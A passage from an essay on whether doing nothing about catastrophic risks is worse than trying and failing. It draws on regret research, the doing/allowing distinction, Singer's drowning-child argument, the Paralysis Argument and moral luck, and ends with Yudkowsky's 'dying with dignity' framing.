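In experiments with a roulette game, players bet one cent on one of 36 numbers. After a loss, they regretted not choosing the winning number more than they regretted choosing their own, by about 11 points out of 100 in one experiment and 16 in another. Regret was weaker when the game highlighted more numbers as "lucky". This could matter for catastrophes, because a trustee who remembers one famous proposal that the fund rejected may feel worse than one who remembers sixteen. However, the stakes were far smaller than in a catastrophe, and every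 player placed a bet, so the experiments didn't measure regret over doing nothing.

### Regret over a week and over a lifetime

When people look back on their own lives, they often give the opposite answer to the one about the investors. Gilovich and Medvec telephoned 60 adults in Syracuse, New York, and 75% said they regretted things they hadn't done more than things they had. This could be because people have more inactions to regret, so the researchers asked another 30 adults to compare their single greatest regret of each kind, and 70% regretted the inaction more.

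They also asked 77 people to describe their biggest regrets. Only 10 of the 213 regrets were about events beyond the person's control, which suggests that people seldom regret what they don't feel responsible for. Of the rest, 63% were about things people had not done, most commonly missing out on education and failing to "seize the moment."

Gilovich and Medvec thought that the passage of time might reconcile these answers with Kahneman and Tversky's. They told students about Dave, who stays at his university, and Jim, who transfers to another, both with bad results. Most students (76%) expected Jim to feel more regret at first, but 64% expected Dave to feel more in the long run. They also asked 32 adults about their own lives. Just over half (53%) said their biggest regret from the past week was something they had done, but 84% said their biggest regret from their whole lives was something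 they had not done.

They suggest several reasons why this might happen:

- People often repair the damage from a mistaken action, for example by leaving a bad marriage or job.
- The fears that stopped them from acting seem less serious years later.
- The bad results of an action are limited to what actually happened, but there is no limit to the good things people can imagine having missed.

Later studies support a weaker version of the pattern. Yeung (2021), *Revisiting the temporal pattern of regret in action and inaction*, repeated four of the five original studies online with 988 people. Yeung and Feldman (2022), *Revisiting the Temporal Pattern of Regret in Action Versus Inaction*, is the published version. Three of the four studies showed the same pattern with smaller effects. In the first survey, the effect fell from 0.50 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The exception was the study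 of people's own recent and lifelong regrets, where the lifelong effect fell from 0.56 to 0.04. Yeung suggests that "action" may have meant different things in different studies, since Jim's action was to change something, while people recalling their own lives thought of anything they had done.

Richardson and Gilovich (2023), in *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*, repeated that last study with 2,600 visitors to a museum in Chicago. Visitors wrote down one action and one inaction that they regretted, either from the last few days or from their whole lives, and showed which they regretted more. Of those asked about the last few days, 58% chose the action, compared with 51% of those asked about their whole lives. Regret shifted towards inaction over time, but only to a nearly even split, and Richardson and Gilovich call this a partial replication. They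 suspect that many of the visitors were children or teenagers, who had fewer years to look back on.

Regrets about inaction can be more common without being more intense. In *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets?*, Towers, Williams and colleagues (2016) analysed answers from 500 New Zealanders about their greatest regret in life. Slightly more than half of the regrets (54%) concerned inactions, but the regrets about actions were slightly more intense. *Investigating the content and correlates of undergraduate students' academic regrets* reports a similar difference in intensity among students on a computer science course.

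The feelings also differ in kind. Kahneman argued that long-term regret about inaction is mostly wistful, a sad but rather pleasant fantasy about what might have been, and not very troubling. He and his opponents tested this together in three studies. *Varieties of regret* (Gilovich, Medvec and Kahneman, 1998) reports that regrets about actions mainly involve "hot" emotions such as anger. Some regrets about inaction were wistful, as Kahneman had argued, but others involved misery and despair. It is therefore too simple to say that people suffer more in the end for what they didn't do.

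### After an earlier failure

Whether inaction feels worse may also depend on what happened before. In *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret* (2002), Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues told 165 Dutch students about two football coaches whose teams both lost 3–0. One coach had brought in three new players for the match, and the other had kept the same team. When the students knew nothing about earlier matches, or knew that both teams had won their previous one, most expected the coach who made changes to feel more regret. When both teams had lost their previous match 4–0, most expected the coach who did nothing to feel more regret.

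Zeelenberg and colleagues explain that a bad result makes action the normal response. Someone who then acts and fails can say "At least I tried!", while someone who does nothing wonders why they didn't act. This is the closest the experiments come to the claim that doing nothing is worse than trying and failing.

It may well describe how people would feel about preparing for a pandemic after living through one. But people will not have lived through an earlier existential catastrophe, so they may never come to see acting as normal and doing nothing as strange. The coaches also had no other use for their three substitutes. "At least I tried" might console the fund's trustees, but it would not help the 2,000 people whom Elsewhere would have saved.

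A missed chance can have the opposite effect and make people less willing to act. Psychologists call this inaction inertia. Someone who has missed a very good offer often turns down a later one that is less good but still worth having. One explanation is that accepting the second offer would remind them of the first and make them regret missing it.

Borborema, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Inaction Inertia Effect*, repeated a 1995 experiment on this with 436 people in Brazil. Participants rated how likely they would be to accept an offer after missing a much better one, after missing a slightly better one, or with no earlier offer. In a scenario about buying a car, people who had missed a much better offer gave an average rating of 2.1 out of 10, compared with 3.6 in each of the other groups. But in a scenario about a fitness centre, people who had missed a much better offer were more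 willing to accept than people who had no earlier offer. Six of the 12 comparisons gave the same result as the original experiment.

The scenarios were all hypothetical, and none involved a risk to other people, but a fund could plausibly react the same way. Suppose it could once have halved a risk for $10 million, and can now only reduce it by a tenth for the same price. The missed opportunity is no reason to refuse if the smaller reduction is still the best use of the money, but regret might lead the trustees to refuse anyway.

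### Expected regret as a reason to try

A trustee might argue that the fund should choose Try because she would otherwise regret the decision for the rest of her life. If she is worried about her own peace of mind, this is a weak reason, since even years of misery for a few trustees matter little compared with 2,000 lives. She more likely means that her regret would be a sign that the fund had made a mistake.

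Regret can be a useful warning. A student who expects to regret giving up the violin may have noticed that she cares about it more than she thought. But people judge their past inaction from a distance, when they have forgotten much of what held them back. Gilovich and Medvec describe a study that asked current and former Cornell University students how an extra course would affect a typical term. The former students, who had left 3.5 years earlier on average, expected less harm to their grades and social lives than the current students did. A trustee looking back after twenty years could similarly remember that the fund might have saved the world and forget that the odds were a million to one.

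Regrets about private life are also a doubtful guide to decisions like the fund's. Most of the inactions people described to Gilovich and Medvec were failures to fulfil themselves, such as not getting enough education. Regrets about wronging someone else more often concerned actions. Gilovich and Medvec add that regrets about action might be more prominent in cultures that put duty to others above self-fulfilment. If so, a trustee deciding on behalf of strangers might have more to fear from an attempt that backfires than from doing nothing.

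She could reply that she would regret doing nothing because it would be unjustified. Towers and colleagues provide some support for this, having found that people felt more intense regret about decisions that lacked a justification or broke their own life rules. But then she has to work out which choice is justified before she can predict her regret, so the prediction adds nothing to the argument. If her regret will depend on the result instead, it counts against Try, which will almost certainly achieve nothing and leave her thinking about the malaria nets.

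### When nobody is left to regret anything

Trying to avoid felt regret leads to absurd advice when the risk is extinction. If the trustees do nothing, either the catastrophe never comes and they have little to regret, or everyone dies and nobody is left to regret it. If they choose Try, they may well survive to regret the wasted money. Trustees who wanted only to spare people regret would therefore leave extinction risks alone. They would also work harder to prevent a disaster that killed 90% of humanity than one that killed everybody, even though the second is worse, because the first would leave hundreds of millions of people to regret it.

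Decision regret avoids this problem because nobody has to feel it. In the fund's table, Idle has a regret of 8 billion lives in the state where nobody survives.

Some people might have time for regret before the end. An asteroid could be visible for months before it hit, and a pandemic could take a year to kill everyone. But recent regrets tend to be about actions, and regret about inaction seems to take decades to become greater. These people would die before then, so someone who had accidentally released the virus would probably feel worse than someone who had turned down a grant for vaccines.

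Even the survivors of a lesser catastrophe would rarely know whether Try would have averted it. Suppose the catastrophe had a one in ten chance of happening if the fund stayed idle, and Try had a one-in-a-million chance of averting it. After the catastrophe, a surviving trustee should think there was only a one in 100,000 chance that Try would have worked. If the catastrophe comes a century from now, today's trustees will have died without finding out. Battigalli and colleagues give global warming as an example of a consequence that a person may care about but not live to see.

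A trustee can still imagine someone looking back on the fund's choice after the end of the world. But this observer can guide the choice only if he knows no more than the trustees do now, in which case he has to weigh the same probabilities and lives as they do.

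## Omission, harm and the duty to help

A choice can be worse than another without being wrong. Someone who gives to a decent charity when she could have given to a better one has made a worse choice, but few people would say she wronged anyone. So even if Idle has a lower expected value than Try, the fund may still be free to choose it. That depends on what people owe to strangers in danger, and on whether the duty not to harm them is stricter than the duty to help them.

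### Doing harm and allowing it

Most people think that pushing a child into a pond is worse than leaving one there. This judgement reflects the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing, the general claim that doing harm needs a stronger justification than allowing the same harm. A person can do harm by inaction or allow it by acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of each: an actor who spoils a play by not turning up, and a donor who lets a starving child die by ringing her lawyer to cancel a payment.

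Philippa Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by looking at the sequence of events that ends in the harm. People do harm when they start such a sequence, or keep one going that would otherwise have stopped. They allow harm when they remove an obstacle to the sequence or fail to step in. Foot thought the distinction matters because people's negative rights against interference are generally stronger than their positive rights to aid.

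Warren Quinn tried to explain why negative rights, which protect people from harm, should be stronger than positive rights to be helped. If killing someone were no harder to justify than letting someone die, others could destroy a man's body whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose. His own wishes wouldn't count, and his body would in effect belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this argument doesn't single out negative rights, because we could just as well give rights over the upper half of the body priority over rights over the lower half. Fiona Woollard's defence meets this objection better. She argues that my body isn't really mine if others may damage it whenever that is useful, or if I have to let them use it whenever they need it. To own anything, people therefore need both protection against harm and permission to allow some harm to others.

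Woollard's argument is convincing when applied to people's bodies and to what they need to live their own lives. It is much less convincing for the fund, because the $10 million was never for the trustees' own use.

Critics of the distinction often begin with a pair of cases from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same to his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thinks Jones is just as bad as Smith, and concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Shelly Kagan also criticises the distinction but doubts this inference, because a factor can matter in some settings without mattering in all of them. Quinn instead points out that the police need less justification than a neighbour does to enter your home without permission, but that an unjustified police raid is at least as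 bad as an unjustified break-in by a neighbour. Similarly, letting someone die may be easier to justify than killing, but just as bad when unjustified. A fund that stays idle for no good reason therefore can't defend itself by saying that it only allowed the harm.

Jonathan Bennett distinguished doing harm from allowing it by how many of the agent's alternatives would have avoided the harm. If I pour salt on a slug, it dies, and it would have lived if I had done almost anything else. If I leave a slug in the path of a car, almost everything else I might have done would also have left it to die. This difference seems morally unimportant, and Bennett suggests that allowing harm seems less bad only because it is usually harder to avoid. But his account misclassifies an assassin whose accomplice will shoot the victim if the assassin hesitates. Most of what the assassin could do would lead to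 the victim's death, so on Bennett's account he merely allows it, even though he pulls the trigger.

That is a good reason to reject Bennett's way of drawing the line, but he may still be right that ease of avoidance explains many of our judgements. The fund can transfer money to a pandemic programme as easily as to anyone else.

### Where the three options fall

If the fund stays idle and a catastrophe occurs that Try would have prevented, the fund has allowed 8 billion deaths. If Try fails without effect, the fund has done no harm. If Try backfires, perhaps because a virus escapes from a laboratory the fund paid for, the fund has done harm. Under the doctrine, inaction that allows a preventable catastrophe is therefore worse than a harmless failure but less bad than a backfire that kills the same number of people.

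However, these results belong to different possible futures. People can allow only what they could have prevented, so in any future where Try would have failed without effect, an idle fund passes up a chance to stop the catastrophe but doesn't allow it. Both Idle and Try also allow 2,000 deaths from malaria, which the fund could have prevented by choosing Elsewhere.

When the fund chooses, it has only probabilities to compare. The doctrine then needs an additional premise, as Foot's own example of a rescue shows. You are driving to save five people from the tide, and the only road is so narrow that you would have to run over someone walking on it. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, credit Kagan with noticing that the doctrine alone doesn't explain why you must stop. It compares doing harm with allowing harm, but driving on would also actively benefit five people.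 To rule out driving on, we have to add that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons to benefit them.

The forum post *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument, and Altruistic Longtermism* treats this second asymmetry as a matter of ratios, so that killing one person to save three is wrong but killing one to save billions is permissible. Such large numbers can't justify the fund, because 8 billion lives are at stake on both sides and the ratio of expected deaths prevented to expected deaths caused is *p* to *q*. Suppose a death the fund causes counts ten times as much as a death it prevents. With *p* at one in a million, Try then beats Idle only if *q* is below 0.1 in a million. It beats Elsewhere only if *q* is below 0.075 in a million, a tenth of the limit when both kinds of death count equally.

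This weighting may still apply to a fund that publishes research when it is a terrorist who uses the research to do harm. Quinn was inclined to exempt harms that come about more directly through another person's wrongdoing. But MacAskill and Mogensen imagine an arms trader who could sell weapons to a brutal dictator, knowing that a competitor will make the sale if he doesn't. It seems clear that he should refuse, even though the dictator would do the killing and his refusal would not make the victims safer.

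Stopping a programme is harder to classify than starting one, and can count as either doing harm or merely allowing it. An enemy who pulls away a firefighter's net as someone falls towards it has killed that person. But on Jeff McMahan's account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, withdrawing protection merely allows harm if you provided the protection yourself and it either isn't working yet or needs more from you to continue. On this view, a fund that stopped paying for its own disease-monitoring network would allow whatever harm followed, but one that sabotaged somebody else's network would do harm.

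### From the pond to a catastrophe

Allowing harm may be wrong even if it is less bad than doing harm. The best-known argument for a duty to help is in Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). He wrote it in November 1971, when war, poverty and a cyclone had left nine million refugees in and around East Bengal without enough food or shelter. Britain had given £14.75 million in aid and had already spent over £275 million developing Concorde.

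Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, Singer says, even though it will muddy their clothes. The study guide *Peter Singer's 'Famine, Affluence, and Morality'* breaks the argument into four premises:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter or medical care are very bad.
2. We can prevent some of this by giving to effective charities.
3. We can do so by giving up purchases that have no moral significance.
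4. If we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it.

It follows that giving is a duty, and that people who spend the money on clothes they don't need are acting wrongly. Singer prefers a stronger fourth premise, which requires us to help unless doing so would sacrifice something of *comparable* moral importance.

Idle is wrong under either version, since Elsewhere would save 2,000 people with unused money. Neither version obviously requires Try. The weaker version doesn't apply, because choosing Try would mean giving up the 2,000 lives, which are morally significant. Under the stronger version, the answer depends on whether 2,000 certain rescues are comparable in moral importance to one chance in a million of saving everybody.

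Uncertainty alone doesn't cancel the duty to help. In the study guide's example, a child in a pond might only be playing, but you should still wade in if the chance of a real emergency is high enough to justify the sacrifice. One in a million is far too low for one child, because if $5,000 is a fair price for a certain rescue, that chance is worth half a cent. The same chance of saving 8 billion lives is worth $40 million. The pond example shows that we should help when helping requires little sacrifice, but the case for acting on a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe still depends on expected value.

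MacAskill and Mogensen give an example that supports considering the number of people at stake. Suppose you may ignore probabilities below some very low threshold. Pressing a button would bring you a modest benefit, and the probability that it would kill someone is just below the threshold. You then learn that it might kill a million people instead, with the same probability. You should obviously reconsider. Their example is about causing deaths, but it would be strange if the number of people mattered there and not when there is a small chance of preventing deaths.

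Singer says it makes no moral difference whether the person in need is a neighbour's child or a Bengali whose name he will never know. The study guide agrees that the reasons to help are equally strong, but thinks ignoring a child in front of you is more blameworthy because it shows less concern for others. This distinction is hard to apply to the fund's example. The victims may seem like anonymous statistics, but a catastrophe that kills everyone would kill the trustees' own children. The fund knows who the victims would be, even though it doesn't know whether anyone needs rescuing.

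People who have not been born are harder to include in a duty of rescue. On the usual comparative account of harm, an act harms a person only if she would otherwise have been better off. Many philosophers reject this account, as MacAskill and Mogensen note, but if it is right, extinction doesn't harm later generations, because they never exist and so are not worse off than they would have been. A duty of rescue owed to particular victims would then cover the 8 billion people alive now and leave out most of Bostrom's 10⁵² possible lives. Someone could still want those lives to exist because the world would be better with them in it, but that reason differs from a duty owed to a particular victim, such as a child drowning in a pond.

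### What nobody has to do

Few people ever come across a drowning child, but there is always another life to save through charity. According to the study guide, a better comparison is an endless line of ponds, where sometimes taking a break and letting a child drown no longer seems so wrong. Some breaks are easy to justify, since an exhausted rescuer saves fewer people. But the schedule that saves the most people might still require someone to give up their friendships and their hope of having children. The guide therefore proposes counting the sacrifice over a lifetime instead of rescue by rescue, because many small sacrifices can add up to an enormous one.

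Singer accepts that people ought to be working full time to relieve great suffering, and says that this counts against ordinary standards of behavior, not against his argument. Pummer (2023), in *The Rules of Rescue*, allows people to pursue their own plans when helping would require too great a sacrifice or take away too much of their autonomy, but he concludes that many people must still help as much over their lives as they would if they were effective altruists.

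This limit protects people who would be giving up their own time and money. A donor who has already given half her income may be entitled to leave pandemics to others. The fund's trustees don't have this excuse, because they would give up nothing of their own by choosing Try or Elsewhere over Idle.

Another limit is that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do. Someone who doesn't know the combination of a safe can open it in one sense, since she could turn the dial to the right numbers, but it would be unfair to tell her that she ought to have opened it. Similarly, the fund can pay for an attempt, but it can't choose to make that attempt the one in a million that works. So it can't have a duty to avert the catastrophe, and at most has a duty to try.

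This gives a clear meaning to the claim that inaction is worse. If the fund had a duty to try, trying and failing fulfilled that duty and doing nothing broke it, even though both led to the same result. But the fund had no duty to try if Elsewhere was the better choice or *q* was too high.

### Feeble attempts

A half-hearted attempt can also be wrong even when doing nothing would have been permissible. *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (Pummer 2019) discusses a puzzle about this raised by the philosopher Joe Horton. Two children are about to die. You can do nothing, lose both arms saving one child, or lose both arms saving both children. Because the sacrifice is so great, it seems permissible to do nothing. It seems wrong to save only one, because you could have saved the other without losing anything more. But if doing nothing is permissible and saving one is wrong,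 it appears to follow that you ought to save neither child rather than just one. That would be terrible advice for someone who dislikes one of the children and is willing to save only the other.

Horton's solution depends on what you are willing to do. If you would give up your arms for one child, you can't use the loss of your arms as an excuse for leaving the other, so you ought to save both. If you won't save both, you ought to do the next best thing and save one. Pummer finds two difficulties with this. Anyone who makes a sacrifice for others was willing to make it, so nobody would ever do more than their duty. And if one person is willing to lose his arms but in the end keeps them, and another was never willing, then only the first has acted wrongly, so the more selfish person would be required to do less.

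Pummer instead denies that you ought to save neither. In his example, one button saves a hundred children, and a second button saves the same hundred and also stops another child from losing a foot. Pressing either will drop you into a pit of red-hot coals. You may refuse to press anything, and it would be wrong to press the first button when you could press the second. But it would be absurd to tell someone who won't press the second that she must therefore let a hundred children die. Pummer thinks that if you are not going to do the best thing, you may do either the next best thing or nothing.

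McMahan (2018), in *Doing Good and Doing the Best*, explains more simply why saving only one child is wrong. Once you have made the sacrifice that would have excused you from helping, saving the other child requires no further sacrifice. He uses Kagan's example of someone who enters a burning building, finds a child and a caged bird, and comes out with the bird. The danger would have justified staying outside, but it can't justify leaving the child once she has faced it. McMahan adds that she would have the same duty to save the child if a crowd had thrown her in.

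Suppose a private donor could sell her house to pay for Try, or for a weaker version that costs the same but has a tenth of the chance of success. She may be free to keep the house. If she sells it and pays for the weaker version because a friend runs it, she does something wrong, even though she has done more for the world than neighbours who kept their houses and did nothing wrong. But she has done no worse for anyone at risk than if she had kept the house, so nobody should tell her that she ought to have done nothing. The fund has fewer excuses than she does because its money is already set aside for doing good, which makes it like the person who is inside the building from the start.

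Choosing Elsewhere over Try isn't feeble in this way. Saving one child in Horton's case leaves the other to die for no reason, but each of the fund's options helps people whom the other would leave without help. McMahan thinks that once you have made the sacrifice, you should still do more good, for example by saving both of one stranger's arms instead of one arm of another. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of Pummer's *The Rules of Rescue* describes a case in which you have $6,000, which can rescue one person from a pond or save two through a malaria charity. Pummer holds that you must save the two. But all these rescues are certain to work, so they don't show that a tiny chance of saving billions takes priority over 2,000 people whom the fund can be sure of saving.

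### Could it be wrong to do almost anything?

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that a strict duty not to harm people leaves almost no room for activity, even activity that seems harmless. They start from the kind of effect that Greaves described, in which a small delay changes which children people conceive. A drive to the supermarket can do this by slightly altering the traffic. The average American driver is in three or four accidents over a lifetime, and about three in every thousand accidents are fatal, so roughly one in a hundred of the new people who drive will be in a fatal accident. Over many generations, the trip may cause hundreds of deaths or more, and prevent about as many.

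These effects cancel out in expectation only if causing a death counts no more than preventing one. MacAskill and Mogensen compare the situation to a pair of enchanted dice. You get $1 for rolling them. A roll below the average saves someone's life, and any other roll kills someone. Anyone who takes the duty not to harm seriously will refuse to roll, and driving to buy milk is a similar gamble. If you stay at home, just as many people may die in the future, but you will mostly be allowing those deaths rather than causing them.

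The good you foresee can't make up the difference either, because the unforeseeable effects are so much larger. Saving a child's life changes the future even more than buying milk. Claiming that doing good is better than allowing good to happen doesn't help. If you could either save one person with a vial of medicine or let somebody else use it to save five, you should obviously hand it over. So it seems you ought to do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen think this conclusion is absurd, and that something must be wrong with the usual asymmetries.

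There have been many attempts to escape this argument. One is that you don't count as doing harm when the chain of events leading to it is too long and tangled. MacAskill and Mogensen reply by imagining a box with millions of unknown mechanisms inside and a button on top. If you know that pressing the button will leave a member of the audience dead, the complexity of the box is no excuse. Another objection is that keeping still can also be a way of doing harm. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you lie there until she suffocates, you haven't merely allowed her to die. This objection makes MacAskill and Mogensen less confident that the argument requires people to keep still, but they see such cases as exceptional, and suspect that if the argument doesn't require stillness, it requires something almost as bad.

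*The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), a blog post, considers the doctrine of double effect, which applies a special ban only to harm that people intend or use as a means. Someone who drives to the shop doesn't intend a fatal crash a century later, and a backfire is never part of the fund's plan, so *q* would need no extra weight. But the special ban would also not cover the driver who kills the person on the path on the way to the beach, since that death isn't intended either, and most people who believe in a duty not to harm would find this unacceptable. The post also suggests that people object to harms mainly when the victim is vivid to them, in which case the ban on running over the walker may have no better basis than a ban on driving to the shop.

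A more promising reply comes from Unruh (2023), who argues in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* that doing harm is no harder to justify than allowing it when the act doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm in advance. A drive to the supermarket meets this condition because it is as likely to save any given stranger as to kill her.

MacAskill and Mogensen had already criticised a similar idea. They think it would be wrong for a town to buy an ambulance whose computer will run over a pedestrian whenever that is necessary to save a greater number of patients on board, even though everyone in the town might be safer with it. I am less sure than they are. Governments approve vaccines that kill a very small number of the people who take them, and lower risk for everyone seems a good justification. If it is, the fund can use it too. The catastrophe would kill everybody,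 so when *p* is greater than *q*, Try lowers every living person's risk compared with Idle. Nobody could complain beforehand that the fund was risking their life for somebody else's benefit, and the stricter limit on *q* would no longer apply.

MacAskill and Mogensen themselves prefer a different way to escape paralysis. An act aimed at improving the very long-term future, such as work against engineered pandemics, may do enough expected good to outweigh its unforeseeable harms. But this excuses only acts of that kind, so "your every motion must be at the service of posterity." On this view, Try may be permissible where buying malaria nets isn't. Try must still be more likely to help than to harm, by whatever margin the duty not to harm requires, so aiming at the long-term future does not excuse an attempt whose *q* is close to its *p*.

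### Strangers and rescuers in law

No court would hold a shopper responsible for a crash that happens a century later. The law also requires much less of bystanders than Singer does. In England and most American states, a stranger who watches a child drown usually commits no crime, unless he has a special relationship with her, such as being her parent, or put her in danger himself. Vermont is an exception, with a maximum fine of $100. Many European countries are stricter. Failing to help in an emergency can lead to up to a year in prison in Germany and up to five in France. These laws cover immediate emergencies in which someone could help without serious danger, so they don't oblige anyone to pay for research on pandemics.

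Someone who starts a rescue takes on a duty to carry it out with reasonable care. Under the traditional American rule, rescuers can be liable if their carelessness makes the danger worse, or if the victim suffers because she relied on their help. A person who tries and fails can therefore be held liable when a person who walked past can't. To avoid discouraging rescue, American states have passed "Good Samaritan" laws, which protect many rescuers from liability for ordinary carelessness, though usually not for gross negligence.

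## Blame for failing and blame for not trying

A court may hold a clumsy rescuer liable but not the bystanders who only watched. That doesn't settle whether the rescuer deserves more blame than they do, because courts have reasons other than blame for holding people liable. A bad outcome is also neither necessary nor sufficient for someone to deserve blame.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel, in *Moral Luck* (1979), starts from the principle, obvious to most people, that we can judge people morally only for what they controlled. If a woman steps on your toes, you stop blaming her once you learn that somebody pushed her. It seems to follow that two people who differ only in their luck deserve the same judgement. But people think that someone who leaves a bath running with a baby in it has done something awful if the baby drowns, and has only been careless if it doesn't. Nagel thinks that both the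 principle and these judgements are too deeply rooted to give up, and that nobody has a satisfactory way to reconcile them.

### Four donors

Suppose four donors could each easily afford an attempt like Try, using money they would otherwise leave in the bank. They all have the same evidence, which suggests a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophe, a one-in-a-million chance that the attempt would avert it, and no danger of a backfire. Suppose also that the catastrophe would leave some survivors who could assign blame.

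| | The catastrophe comes | The catastrophe doesn't come |
|---|---|---|
| Tried | Leila | Marcus |
| Did nothing | Nadia | Oscar |

Leila's attempt fails because the catastrophe happens anyway, and Marcus's fails because the catastrophe he tried to prevent was never going to happen. If the survivors learn that Nadia turned down a chance to help, they will probably be furious with her. Nobody will be furious with Oscar, who may even look sensible for keeping his money, while Marcus looks like a crank.

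None of the four controlled whether the catastrophe happened. On Nagel's principle, Oscar therefore deserves as much blame as Nadia, and Leila deserves as much credit as Marcus. With these numbers, there is no catastrophe nine times out of ten, so most inactive people, including Oscar, escape blame. Anyone who notices inaction only after a disaster will miss most cases of it.

It is also easy to exaggerate what Nadia did. If she stays idle, the catastrophe happens in 100,000 of a million possible futures, and her attempt would have averted it in just one of those. She can be blamed only for passing up that chance, which Oscar also passed up.

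In the one future where her money would have saved everybody, Nadia allowed all those deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's distinction between the scope of responsibility and its degree. A murderer is responsible for more than someone whose shot misses, because only the murderer is responsible for a death, but both may be equally blameworthy. Likewise, Nadia would be responsible for more in that one future without being a worse person in it. This seems right, especially since nobody could tell which future she was in.

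So if Nadia and Oscar deserve more blame than Leila and Marcus, it must be for what they chose. They could have given everybody a slightly better chance at little cost to themselves, and they didn't bother. That seems a good reason for some blame. But the example leaves out any better use for the money, and if Oscar had spent it on malaria nets, it would be hard to say why he deserved blame.

Nagel would find this too simple, because he thinks the result of a decision made under uncertainty helps determine what the person has done. If the American Revolution had failed bloodily and led to harsher repression, he says, Washington and Jefferson would still have made a noble attempt, but they would have had to blame themselves for what it brought on their compatriots. He also thinks it matters morally whether a rescuer carries a man safely out of a fire or accidentally drops him twelve storeys.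 In both examples, though, the failed attempt hurts somebody. They may be a reason to judge a backfire harshly, but not to blame Leila, whose attempt hurt nobody.

People may also treat failure as evidence of a lack of commitment. We rarely know how hard someone tried, so we judge by whether they succeeded. This is reasonable when effort makes a large difference to the result, as it does in most exams. But at Leila's odds, a devoted donor fails 999,999 times in a million and a fraud fails every time, so we learn almost nothing about her commitment from her failure.

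Luck also affects who faces the choice. Nagel points out that ordinary Germans under the Nazis had to pass a moral test that people elsewhere never faced. Many of those people would have failed it too, but we don't condemn them. Similarly, perhaps most people would leave $10 million unused if they were trustees, but they never become trustees. Zimmerman accepts the surprising conclusion that a person who would have done wrong is as blameworthy as one who did, even if there is nothing in particular to blame them for. On this view, an idle trustee is no worse than all the people who would have been equally idle in the same job. The view is consistent, but it makes blame depend on facts about people that hardly anyone could find out.

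### The lorry driver

Nagel wrote his article in reply to Bernard Williams, who described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. In Sussman's version (*Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, 2014), the driver is sober, attentive and driving at a safe speed when the child darts out in front of him. We would still expect the driver to feel something like self-reproach. Williams called this feeling "agent-regret" and wrote of the driver that "there is something special about his relation to this happening". A bystander can wish that the accident hadn't happened, but the driver wishes that *he* had done otherwise, and he may want to make amends to the family.

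The philosopher Susan Wolf thinks that a good person takes responsibility for the results of their actions in this way, even where justice doesn't require it. On this view, we can expect more from the driver than from a luckier one without blaming him more. Some critics reply that we do blame people more when they cause greater harm, and don't just expect them to feel worse, but that is more true of careless drivers than of this one.

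A donor whose careful attempt backfires is in the driver's position. She may have made the right choice given her evidence and still feel terrible about what it led to, and we would think less of her if she shrugged it off. Einstein's later remarks about his letter to Roosevelt could express this kind of regret. Leila has much less reason to feel it, because her attempt changed nothing.

It is less clear what Nadia should feel. The driver's regret depends on what he did to the child, and Nadia did nothing to anyone. But Wringe (2025), in *Collective Regret and Collective Obligation without Collective Agents*, argues that regret can be appropriate for people who could have helped form a group that would have prevented some harm, even if no person or existing group could have prevented it. If so, it could be appropriate for Nadia to regret not offering help, although her money alone would almost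 certainly have achieved nothing.

Agent-regret is a poor guide to choosing, though. *Agent-Regret, Finitude, and the Irrevocability of the Past* defends a reading of Williams on which people can regret a past decision for reasons they couldn't have acted on at the time. The lorry driver could not have prevented the accident by deliberating more carefully. The only sure way to avoid his kind of regret is never to drive, and a fund that refused every project with any chance of backfiring would be making the same mistake as someone who gave up driving for that reason.

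### What counts as trying

Leila deserves credit only if she really tried. On Yaffe's account of attempts, a donor who would be just as happy if the project did nothing hasn't tried to prevent a catastrophe. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a less obvious way to fall short in *Trying to Try* (2008). Someone who sets out to flip a switch looks for a plan that will get it flipped, but someone who sets out to *try* to flip it may settle for a plan that might work. Almost any plan meets that standard, just as buying a lottery ticket is enough for someone who only wants to try to make a million dollars.

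Yudkowsky thinks people find it much easier to convince themselves that they have maximised their chances than that they will succeed. The first plan they think of seems to them the best available, and whatever they can spare without inconvenience seems to be all they have. He would rather they asked what needs to be done, even if it takes three times their life savings.

Some readers objected. One had failed to become a historian before succeeding in becoming a mathematician, and thought it would have been stupid to give up sleep and everything else for history. Another said that he often tries things to learn from the failure. A second rocket may explode as the first did, but this time the engineers will have instruments in place to record what went wrong.

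Both objections seem fair, and both apply to the fund. Its trustees can't decide to win, because with a one-in-a-million chance they will almost certainly lose whatever they do. They also have to be willing to give up on Try if malaria nets are a better use of the money, which is difficult for people who have vowed to accept only victory. A well-documented failure may also help the next attempt, if there is still time for one.

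But Yudkowsky is right that trying can become an excuse. Try has worse odds than some lottery tickets, so nobody can tell a serious attempt from a token one by its chance of success alone. Better evidence is whether the trustees looked for a better option before they paid, and whether they would have switched if they had found one. A fund that chose the first proposal in the pile so that it could say it had done its part deserves much less credit than Leila, though both failed.

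### Dying with dignity

By 2022, Yudkowsky believed that AI would almost certainly wipe out humanity. It is hard to stay motivated if you think nothing you do can make survival likely. *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds*, a brief account of his response, lists three ways to deal with this problem. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works.) People can change their psychology, which is very hard, change their beliefs, which is usually called hope, or change their goal. Yudkowsky proposed that people change their goal from humanity's survival to improving its log odds of survival. He called this "dying with dignity".

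If P is the probability that humanity survives, then

log odds = log₂(P / (1 − P))

Each doubling of the odds of survival adds one unit, or bit, of dignity. Survival is all or nothing, but the log odds can always go a little higher, so there is always something left to achieve.

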